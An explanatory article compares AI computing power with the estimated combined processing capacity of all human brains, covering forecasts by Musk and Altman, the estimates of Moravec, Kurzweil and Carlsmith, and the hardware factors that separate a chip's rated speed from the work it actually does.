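# Artificial intelligence with more processing capacity than all human brains combined

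## What does it mean for an AI to exceed all human brains combined?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have compared computers with the human brain since the 1970s, usually by counting how many operations each can perform per second. Multiplying the figure for one brain by the number of people alive gives a total for humanity, and the claim that AI will soon surpass the whole human race is often based on such a total. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made a widely reported version of the claim in Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he thought AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and that "probably by 2030 or 2031" it would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively".

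Musk has since repeated the forecast. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, reported in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Elon Musk*, he again said AI would pass human intelligence, including knowledge, behaviour and culture, in about five years. In a podcast released in December, which Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* summarises, he predicted a margin of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so that even trillions of people could not keep up. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports a forecast by Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. He said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could lie inside data centers than outside them by the end of 2028.

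These statements are about intelligence, and nobody has a test that would show when one of them had come true. Altman instead pointed to performance, in a remark quoted by Outlook Business that AI systems had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research. At Davos, Musk cited only "the rate at which AI is progressing", which Business Today (2026) attributes to advances in computing power and software. The quantities he discussed there were chip production and electricity supply. He said that chip production was growing exponentially and electricity supply far more slowly, and that the industry might soon make more chips than it could power.

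The amount of computation an AI performs, the amount of useful work it does and its ability to get its way are separate things. Computing power is attractive as evidence because people can count chips, but a forecast of computing power does not establish the other two. An idle data center does no work despite all its computing power, and a system that does a great deal of work for its owners may not make any decisions.

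### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures its speed, like miles and miles per hour. People often confuse the two because their names are nearly identical.

The computing power of a fleet of AI chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, or about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The definition has to include the precision, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number, because the same chip runs faster on shorter numbers. A newer chip with twice the speed of an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. At peak speed, one H100 would perform about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, though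 real work never reaches that speed.

AI companies use their chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, over weeks or months, until the model's outputs fit its training data or earn high scores. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody gives it a question or task. Only inference looks much like a person at work. Training is closer to schooling, and it happens once for a model that may then run in millions of copies. A count of chips covers both uses, since much of the same hardware can do either.

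### From one brain to eight billion

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, connected by between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and runs on about 20 watts. To estimate its computing speed, researchers must also assume how often signals cross a synapse and how many arithmetic operations each crossing equals. Published estimates differ by many factors of ten.

Whatever the answer, the next step is the same:

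humanity's total = number of people × estimate for one brain

With 8.2 billion people and an estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s for each brain, the total is 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or 82 billion H100-equivalents. Demographers know the world's population to within a few percent, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate for one brain. An estimate a hundred times lower would reduce the total by the same factor, to 820 million H100-equivalents.

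A brain-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to a stated estimate for one human brain. It doesn't imply that a computer with that much power has a mind. Parity with humanity is the point at which AI computing power equals the estimated total for all living human brains. That total includes the brains of infants and sleeping people, so, like a chip's rated speed, it measures capacity rather than actual use.

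The combined capacity of all human brains is a speed, so it cannot be compared directly with the size of a training run, which is a number of operations. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s eleven or twelve days at peak speed. On the estimate above, all human brains combined would perform that many operations in a little over a second.

Eight billion human brains, at 20 watts each, use about 160 gigawatts. In the Davos talk, Musk put average electricity use in the United States at 500 gigawatts. By that figure, all human brains together use roughly a third as much power as the United States uses in electricity.

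### Where the comparison comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, after finding that a mainframe could not manage even simple stereo vision in real time. Many in the field then thought existing computers were fast enough and only theory was missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. For the book *Mind Children* (1988), he started instead from the retina, the one part of the nervous system whose function engineers could reproduce, and scaled up by the number of neurons to reach 10^13.

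A decade later, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) scaled from the retina to the whole brain by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The retina sends the brain about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10^14 instructions per second.

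Between the two books, Moravec's estimate rose tenfold, and the price of the machine he had in mind fell tenfold, from $10,000 to $1,000. His forecast date hardly moved, from 2020 or 2030 to about 2030, because computing had been getting cheaper at an accelerating rate. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicts that the hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

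Moravec's dates were for one brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the calculation to all human brains. He assumed that a brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, which makes 2 × 10^16 for one brain. He called this figure "conservatively high" and acknowledged that other estimates were ten to a thousand times lower. In the book's notes, he rounded the figure to 10^16 and multiplied it by a future population of 10 billion, which gives 10^26 calculations per second for the human race.

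Kurzweil then compared the world's computers with that total. A billion machines in 2019, each as powerful as one brain, would reach 10^25, a tenth of humanity's capacity. Ten years of annual doubling would bring them to 10^28 by 2029, a hundred times humanity's capacity, and more than 99 percent of all computing on Earth would then be nonhuman. At that pace, closing the tenfold gap would take a little over three years, so computers would overtake humanity in about 2022 or 2023. In the same book, Kurzweil also projected the capacity of a single personal computer. It would match one human brain for $1,000 around 2020, the brains of the entire United States population by 2048, and a trillion brains by 2060.

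Kurzweil's next book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), kept the estimate of 10^26 calculations per second for all human brains. Its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), estimates that 10^16 per brain is enough to reproduce what each region does, while simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19. With the lower figure, $1,000 would buy one brain's capacity around 2023 and the whole human race's around 2049.

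The book's main argument, however, is about industrial output. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, reconstructs it. In the early 2030s, the world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing, and each $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second. Each year's new hardware would therefore perform at least 10^26 calculations per second, as many as all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, the yearly addition would be a billion times larger, and Kurzweil placed the "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, at that time.

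AI Impacts finds two weaknesses in the argument. The first is that it compares one year's hardware production, rather than the total stock of hardware, with the total stock of human brains. This matters little if computers last only a few years. The second and more serious weakness is that it is unclear why exceeding human brains a billionfold should transform society in the 2040s when matching them ten or fifteen years earlier would not.

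Hardware has progressed more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. An H100 reaches a twentieth of his 1999 figure for one brain and costs tens of thousands of dollars, not $1,000. The 10^28 he expected by 2029 would take ten trillion H100-equivalents, far more than any existing fleet contains. Kurzweil was more careful about the relation between hardware and intelligence than many who have repeated his numbers. In his 2005 book, he calls computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and says the software matters even more. He expected that software to come from scanning and reverse-engineering the brain. Developers instead built today's systems by training large networks on text and other data, without first working out how the brain is organised.

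### Three readings of the claim

Kurzweil's predicted dates for machines to exceed all human brains combined range from the early 2020s to 2049. Most of that spread comes from whether he was counting every computer on Earth or a single desktop computer, not from his views on brains or the pace of progress. Current versions of the claim can also mean different things, and at least three meanings are possible.

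One version of the claim counts **all the AI chips in the world together**. Kurzweil's figures for 2019 and 2029 do this with ordinary computers, and Altman's phrase about data centers fits this version too. It is the easiest version to check and the one that comes true earliest. It also implies the least, because the world's chips belong to rival owners and run unrelated jobs, from answering homework questions to training competing models, and no one can direct them all at one task. No one can direct eight billion human brains at one task either, so the comparison is at least even-handed.

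One version counts only **the chips that one company or state controls**. This is the version that bears on political and economic power, because a single owner can use its hardware for a single purpose. An owner with a tenth of the world's AI chips would reach humanity's total only when the world had ten times that total, a little over three years after the world first reached it if computing power doubled every year. Control is also a matter of degree, since a company that rents out its data centers owns the chips but its customers decide what to run on them. In New Delhi, Altman combined the forecast about intellectual capacity with a warning against centralising the technology.

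**One system that acts as a unit** could be a single model or many copies working to a common plan. Musk's wording at Davos leaves open whether "AI" means one system or all of them. In the December interview, Musk seemed to mean one system, imagining a superintelligence that observes human societies much as researchers observe chimpanzees. To act as a unit, copies would need software that divides a problem among them and combines the results. A million copies that each answer a different customer do not qualify, however many chips they use. If the machines count as a coordinated whole, then "all of humanity collectively" should mean people as they cooperate through science, markets and governments, rather than a sum of individual brains.

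A system of this last kind can beat people at a particular task without hardware as powerful as a human brain. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997. Kurzweil estimated that a much faster supercomputer, which IBM was then building on Deep Blue's design, would still be 2,000 times slower than one human brain.

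## How much computation does one human brain do?

Researchers estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to perform to do what a brain does. They use this indirect measure because a brain does not itself perform floating-point operations. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them in neuroscience.

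Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, such as reviewing a paper submitted to the journal *Nature*, given the right software. His answer is an estimate of a sufficient amount of computing power, not of the brain's own speed or the minimum needed. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge anyone knows is steel. A builder who works out how many bricks would do the work of the steel might learn that 100,000 are enough, even though a cleverer design might need far fewer.

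Carlsmith tried four ways of estimating how much computation a brain does: counting the signals between brain cells, scaling up from a part of the brain that computers can match, dividing the brain's power use by the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, and comparing how fast brains and chips move information.

### Counting signals between neurons

Most published estimates use what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, which he gives the most weight. A neuron receives signals through fine branches called dendrites. When the voltage across its outer membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, where the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. The size of that change depends on the strength of the synapse, and many neuroscientists think the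 brain stores most of what it learns in those strengths.

The method counts how many spikes arrive at synapses each second and assigns a number of operations to each arrival:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

With low inputs: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

With high inputs: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten, partly because synapses are too small for an ordinary microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

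Older estimates often assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith thinks this is far too high, mainly because of the energy that spikes use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have enough energy to fire an average of about 0.16 times a second, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings may make firing rates look too high because they tend to pick up the busiest cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

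The older forecasts depend heavily on the firing rate. Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second for each connection is the rate of a synapse that operates again as soon as it has reset, every five milliseconds. At one spike per second, his 1999 estimate for a brain would fall from 2 × 10^16 to 10^14 calculations per second.

The number of operations per spike is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a program represents the arrival of a spike by adding the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. That takes one FLOP, and Carlsmith guesses that eight-bit numbers would be precise enough. The higher figure of 100 FLOP allows for more complex effects. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar includes 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds.

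A program must also work out, perhaps a thousand times a second or more, whether each neuron fires. Simple models of firing need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and more detailed ones about a million. For 10^11 neurons, that again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike for learning, partly because the usual way of training an artificial neural network takes only about twice as much computation per step as running it. He rounds to the nearest power of ten, so adding these figures together leaves the range at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

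Brains also signal in other ways, which Carlsmith expects to add little computation. Neurons release slow-moving molecules called neuropeptides, but it may take several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, also respond to signals and influence neurons. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at roughly one to one, not the ten to one that scientists long believed. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, so if glia did most of the brain's computing, they would do it with very little energy.

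The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a program can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, even a single FLOP per update would require between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, before accounting for any of the complications.

The method also can't be checked against a working example. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers don't know enough about what the cells do, which seems to be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of computing power. The same lack of knowledge affects every estimate for the human brain.

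The method could also overestimate the computation needed. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons, perhaps because many unreliable cells carry the same signal. If so, a program could model the group without modeling each cell. Carlsmith finds the arguments that less computation than his range would be enough more convincing than the arguments that more is needed, although he adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

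### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Moravec's calculation from the retina uses the functional method, which starts from what a part of the brain does rather than how its cells work. Carlsmith starts from the same 10^9 calculations per second for the retina, but he scales up by weight, energy use and the numbers of neurons and synapses as well as by volume. Depending on the measure, the whole brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, so his estimates range from 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

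Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Including these functions would raise his estimate, but it is unclear by how much.

More recent models lead to very different estimates. Two research groups trained neural networks to predict the spikes that cells in an animal's retina send towards the brain in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that running such networks for the million or so output cells in a human retina would take 10^13 FLOP/s with one group's design and 10^14 with the other's. Scaling these figures up in the same way gives a range of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

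For the same piece of tissue, the networks need at least ten thousand times as much computation as Moravec's program. The gap probably comes partly from the retinal functions that Moravec left out, and partly from the fact that he asked what it takes to find edges and motion in an image, whereas the networks had to reproduce the cells' spikes. The networks' size also reflects choices by their designers, who had not tried to find the smallest network that would work. For these reasons, Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence.

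The functional method can also start from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. Carlsmith's middle estimate goes like this:

1. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^9 FLOP to label one picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that pace the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s.
2. People still recognised objects more reliably than such networks in 2020, especially in unfamiliar settings. A hundred times more computation might close the gap, which brings the figure to 10^12.
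3. The visual cortex holds between 1 and 10 percent of the brain's neurons. If recognising a picture takes 1 percent of its capacity, the task uses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain.
4. Dividing 10^12 by those fractions gives between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

With other guesses at steps 2 and 3, the range widens to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith says he more or less pulled his largest multiplier "out of thin air".

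The 1 percent in step 3 may not have a true value. The visual cortex does much more than label pictures, and in mice its activity also reflects how the animal is moving. Carlsmith compares the difficulty to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may have no sensible answer, even though "at least a millionth" seems a safe reply. He concludes from the exercise only that the range from the mechanistic method is probably not far too low.

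### Dividing the brain's power by the cost of erasing a bit

The limit method relies on physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be in two states, and erasing it leaves only one, which lowers the entropy (roughly, the number of possible arrangements) of the computer. Total entropy cannot fall, so the computer must release at least a certain amount of heat into its surroundings:

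minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second

Converting erasures into FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary FLOP on eight-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least eight bits. At eight bits per FLOP, a perfect computer with the brain's power supply could perform at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. The digital circuits used in practice for multiplication also erase bits in intermediate steps, about 500 for each eight-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

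These figures are upper limits because they assume that the brain spends all of its energy erasing bits, and that each erasure uses the least energy physics allows, known as the Landauer minimum. In fact, perhaps 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep, such as making proteins. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the Landauer minimum, and even one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, releases over 30 times the minimum. Estimating the brain's actual computation would require knowing how far below these limits it operates, which this calculation doesn't show.

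The figure may not be a true upper limit, because a computer can in theory perform any calculation with reversible operations, which keep enough information to run backwards and so do not have to erase bits. A brain that worked this way could do more computation than the limit on erasing bits suggests. However, reversible hardware would need extraordinary precision, and the brain is warm and noisy and moves many of its signals by diffusion, which cannot be reversed without using energy. Several of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain does not compute reversibly, though not all of them agreed. He thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain would take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but he bases this more on how wasteful the brain's parts are than on Landauer's principle.

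### Comparing how brains and chips move information

A fast processor is little use if data reaches it too slowly, so engineers try to keep a computer's processing speed in proportion to how fast it can move data. If the brain evolved a similar balance, the rate at which it moves information internally should be a clue to its computing power. Carlsmith calls this the communication method and discusses it only briefly.

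Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was advising Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain can move about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. Nvidia's V100, an older chip with about a tenth of an H100's speed, can move 3 × 10^11 bytes per second to other chips and 10^12 to and from its own memory. The chip moves data faster in both cases, so perhaps the brain's computing power is also no greater than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

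Starting the comparison from memory would give a different result. At one byte per synapse, the brain could hold the same amount of data as 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform at least 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The method gives no reason why communication should be a better guide than storage.

AI Impacts made a similar comparison using traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a supercomputer can follow links through a large network. Its *Brain performance in FLOPS* puts the brain at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The group found that eight supercomputers performed between 500 and 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If brains have the same ratio, one brain would perform between about 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

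The TEPS estimate is less independent of the mechanistic method than it looks. AI Impacts counts each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed, so its TEPS figure is its estimate of how many spikes arrive each second. It multiplies that number by 500 or 600 FLOP, a figure that comes from the design of supercomputers, while Carlsmith multiplies the number of spikes by 1 to 100 FLOP.

### How much happens inside a single neuron?

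Estimates differ most over how much computation a single neuron does. Low estimates treat a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. But neurons receive most of their inputs on branches called dendrites, where inputs that arrive close together can reinforce one another, and the dendrites can produce spikes themselves. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

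The neuroscientist David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure this hidden complexity in a study released in 2019 and published in 2021. They fed random signals into the synapses of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. Because this ties the complexity to a specific part of the cell, the result is less likely to be a quirk of the training.

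Carlsmith calculates that running the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one for each neuron in a brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers reached a similar total, about 10^21, by estimating the computations that dendrites and other parts of the cell might perform.

The choice of neuron model alone can change the total by a factor of a hundred million:

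| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in AI, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces known firing patterns with two equations | about 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the membrane | about 10^6 | about 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network trained by Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10^10 | about 10^21 |

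The seven-layer network may be bigger than it needs to be. Beniaguev and colleagues call its size an upper bound because a smaller network might work equally well. They also set it the demanding task of predicting both the exact timing of spikes and the cell's voltage. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues tried to predict only how often a detailed model neuron fired, and a two-layer network captured 94 percent of the variation. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain relies on the timing of individual spikes or on their average rate. Carlsmith guesses that the rate is enough in many cases but not all. In both studies, the network imitated a computer model, and nobody knows how faithfully such models represent living cells.

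Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic and then another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, offered a more general argument. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each decision about whether a total is high enough takes 10. A neuron that only adds up its inputs and makes one decision then needs 1,010 FLOP. If its dendrites form ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and makes its own decision before passing the result on, the neuron needs only 1,120. A branching tree cannot have more decision points than inputs, so on these assumptions dendrites could increase the computation by a factor of about 11 at most.

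The argument compares the computation needed when the program processes every input at every time step, but Carlsmith's lower figures count only the moments when spikes arrive. If hundreds of branch points needed updating every millisecond, those figures could rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

A deeper objection is that simulating a device can take far more computation than doing its job. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the mechanistic method to a V100 without knowing how the chip works. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. At one FLOP per transistor per cycle, the estimate would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can perform. Programmers have actually simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers, one transistor at a time. The simulation ran at only a thousandth of the chip's original speed, on a computer with a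 clock about a thousand times faster.

The same may be true of neurons. One neuron in the locust helps the insect jump away from approaching objects, and the elaborate electrical behaviour of its dendrites appears to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a multiplication and a logarithm. A program could do that arithmetic without simulating any currents. Something can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but the hurricane itself could not be used to run the forecast.

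This objection is also limited, because replacing a neuron with something that needs less computation requires knowing what the neuron does, and nobody knows that for most of the brain. A simple substitute might leave out the part that matters. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living neuron from the cortex to recognise handwritten digits, a task that their network could learn. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do much more than add up their inputs. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

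For now, the 10^21 figures are best treated as estimates of the computation needed to copy neurons in detail. They would apply to a comparison of useful work only if the brain's abilities depended on most of that detail. The evidence that they do is weak but not negligible, and it is the main reason to include a high case in any forecast.

### The range of estimates

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He sees less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed. He calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and says that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

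Other estimates are much higher. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which means running a working copy of it in software. Their estimate depends on how detailed the copy must be. Tracking the spikes of individual neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s. Adding the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell would raise this to 10^22, and adding the cell's chemistry would raise it to 10^25. Participants at a workshop on brain emulation considered these three levels of detail the most plausible, although people who attend such a workshop are not a representative sample of neuroscientists. Reproducing the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s.

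AI Impacts lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 and says that some do not look credible even at first sight. The group has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

Much of this spread exists because the estimates measure different things. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to copy a brain, while Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to match its performance. Carlsmith's measure is the relevant one for comparing AI with the human workforce, since an AI system can do a person's work without resembling a brain inside. Estimates of the computation needed to match performance still differ by several factors of ten, as the table shows. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 equals one brain in processing capacity.

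| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for one brain | H100-equivalents for one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.01 to 100 |
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 | 0.001 to 1 |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10 to 100,000 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 0.01 to 300 |
| Communication, by AI Impacts' method | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10 to 300 |
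| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 2 million |
| Emulation, by Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 to 10^25 | 1,000 to 10 billion |

If each brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, the world's 8.2 billion people together do as much computation as 8.2 billion H100s. The total would be 82 million H100s at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain and 820 billion at 10^17, the ends of Carlsmith's main range, and 8.2 quadrillion at 10^21. If AI computing power doubled every year, it would match humanity's total about 20 years later at 10^21 FLOP/s per brain than at 10^15.

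## Are operations per second the right way to compare brains with chips?

Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as the rating of one H100. But a chip's rating is its top speed at one kind of arithmetic when it doesn't have to wait for data. Real programs run slower, sometimes hundreds of times slower, and two chips with the same rating can do very different amounts of work.

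### Numerical precision

Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes less circuitry, so a chip can do more multiplications at once. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, performs 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s at four bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. By the halving rule, it performs about a quarter of that at 16 bits. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip matches about nine brains at four bits and about two at 16 bits. Manufacturers often quote "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because they assume that half the numbers are zeros and that the chip can skip them.

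A fair comparison would use the lowest precision that is still adequate. Carlsmith guessed that eight bits would be enough to represent the strength of a synapse, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits to eight or four. Counting a fleet of chips at eight bits instead of 16 doubles its capacity, which brings parity with humanity a year closer if computing power doubles every year. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below four bits, so developers cannot expect much more speed from lowering precision.

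### Moving the data

Engineers call the internal numbers of a language model its weights. To produce a token, the chip has to read every weight it uses from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and uses all of them for every token. An H100 can read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so for a single user it can produce at most:

(3.35 × 10^12) ÷ (7 × 10^10) ≈ 48 tokens per second

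Each weight needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. At 48 tokens per second, that is about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The chip's peak at eight bits is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so its utilisation, the share of peak speed it achieves in real work, is about a third of one percent. The rest of the time, the arithmetic circuits are waiting for data.

Operators raise utilisation by serving many users together, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them. In this example, keeping the arithmetic circuits busy would take about 300 simultaneous requests. This is harder in practice, because each request also needs its own record of the text so far, which takes up memory and gives the chip more data to read. High utilisation is easier to reach in training, which processes many thousands of tokens at once. Large training runs typically reach a third to a half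 of peak speed.

Serving more people at once also makes each of them wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes two test results for Nvidia's 72-chip Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which has the same FLOP/s rating in both. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, 61 times as many, but each user received only 32. For one request in ten, the first token took more than nine seconds to arrive.

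Comparing Nvidia's H200 with its H100 almost isolates the effect of memory. The two chips have the same processor and FLOP/s, but the H200 has more memory, and that memory is faster. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens with a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Its memory is only 1.4 times as fast, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra capacity, which lets it serve more requests together.

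The largest models don't fit on one chip. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, and eight H100 chips hold 640. Operators must use fewer bits per number or spread the model over more chips, which have to exchange partial results for every token. The links between chips are slower than each chip's own memory, so communication can limit the speed.

Even a busy chip may be doing unnecessary work. Nexithon Technologies also reports a test by WEKA and Nebius, which ran 512 coding sessions on eight Nvidia B300 chips. Sixty percent of the computation used to read in text repeated work the chips had done earlier in the same session. Saving the results in shared storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7 times. WEKA sells storage, so it had an interest in that result, but the waste is real, and a utilisation figure would have counted it as work.

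### What the brain does differently

A brain has no separate memory to read from, because the synapses that store what it has learned also do the computing.

Spikes also take so much energy that most neurons stay silent at any moment. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, estimates that no more than 1 percent can fire at the same time. AI chips are bad at handling such sparse activity because their speed comes from multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers. If they had to pick out a few active neurons scattered among billions, memory access would again slow them down.

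Neurons are also slower than chips. A spike lasts about a millisecond and travels at no more than 100 metres per second, while signals in a data center's cables travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. If each neuron takes five milliseconds to respond, a signal can pass through only 100 neurons in a row in half a second. In the same time, a chip goes through nearly a billion cycles. The brain compensates by using a vast number of synapses in parallel. A quadrillion slow operations done in parallel in a second give the same FLOP/s as a quadrillion done by a few thousand fast circuits, but only the fast circuits can complete a long chain of steps in that second.

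### Traversed edges per second

The TEPS figure that AI Impacts converted into FLOP/s can also be used directly, to compare brains with computers on communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* takes the unit from a supercomputer test called Graph 500. The computer builds a large random network of points and links, picks 64 starting points, and searches outwards from each one, link by link, until it has reached every point it can. Following links takes almost no arithmetic, but the computer constantly has to fetch data from unpredictable places.

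Counting one link per spike at a synapse gives the brain's range:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The best computer in November 2014, the American supercomputer Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13, which is slightly above the bottom of the brain's range and about a thirtieth of the top. At the average ratio AI Impacts found among supercomputers, a machine with that score would perform about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, enough for 14 brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. So the computer was well ahead of the brain in arithmetic but, at best, roughly level with it in communication.

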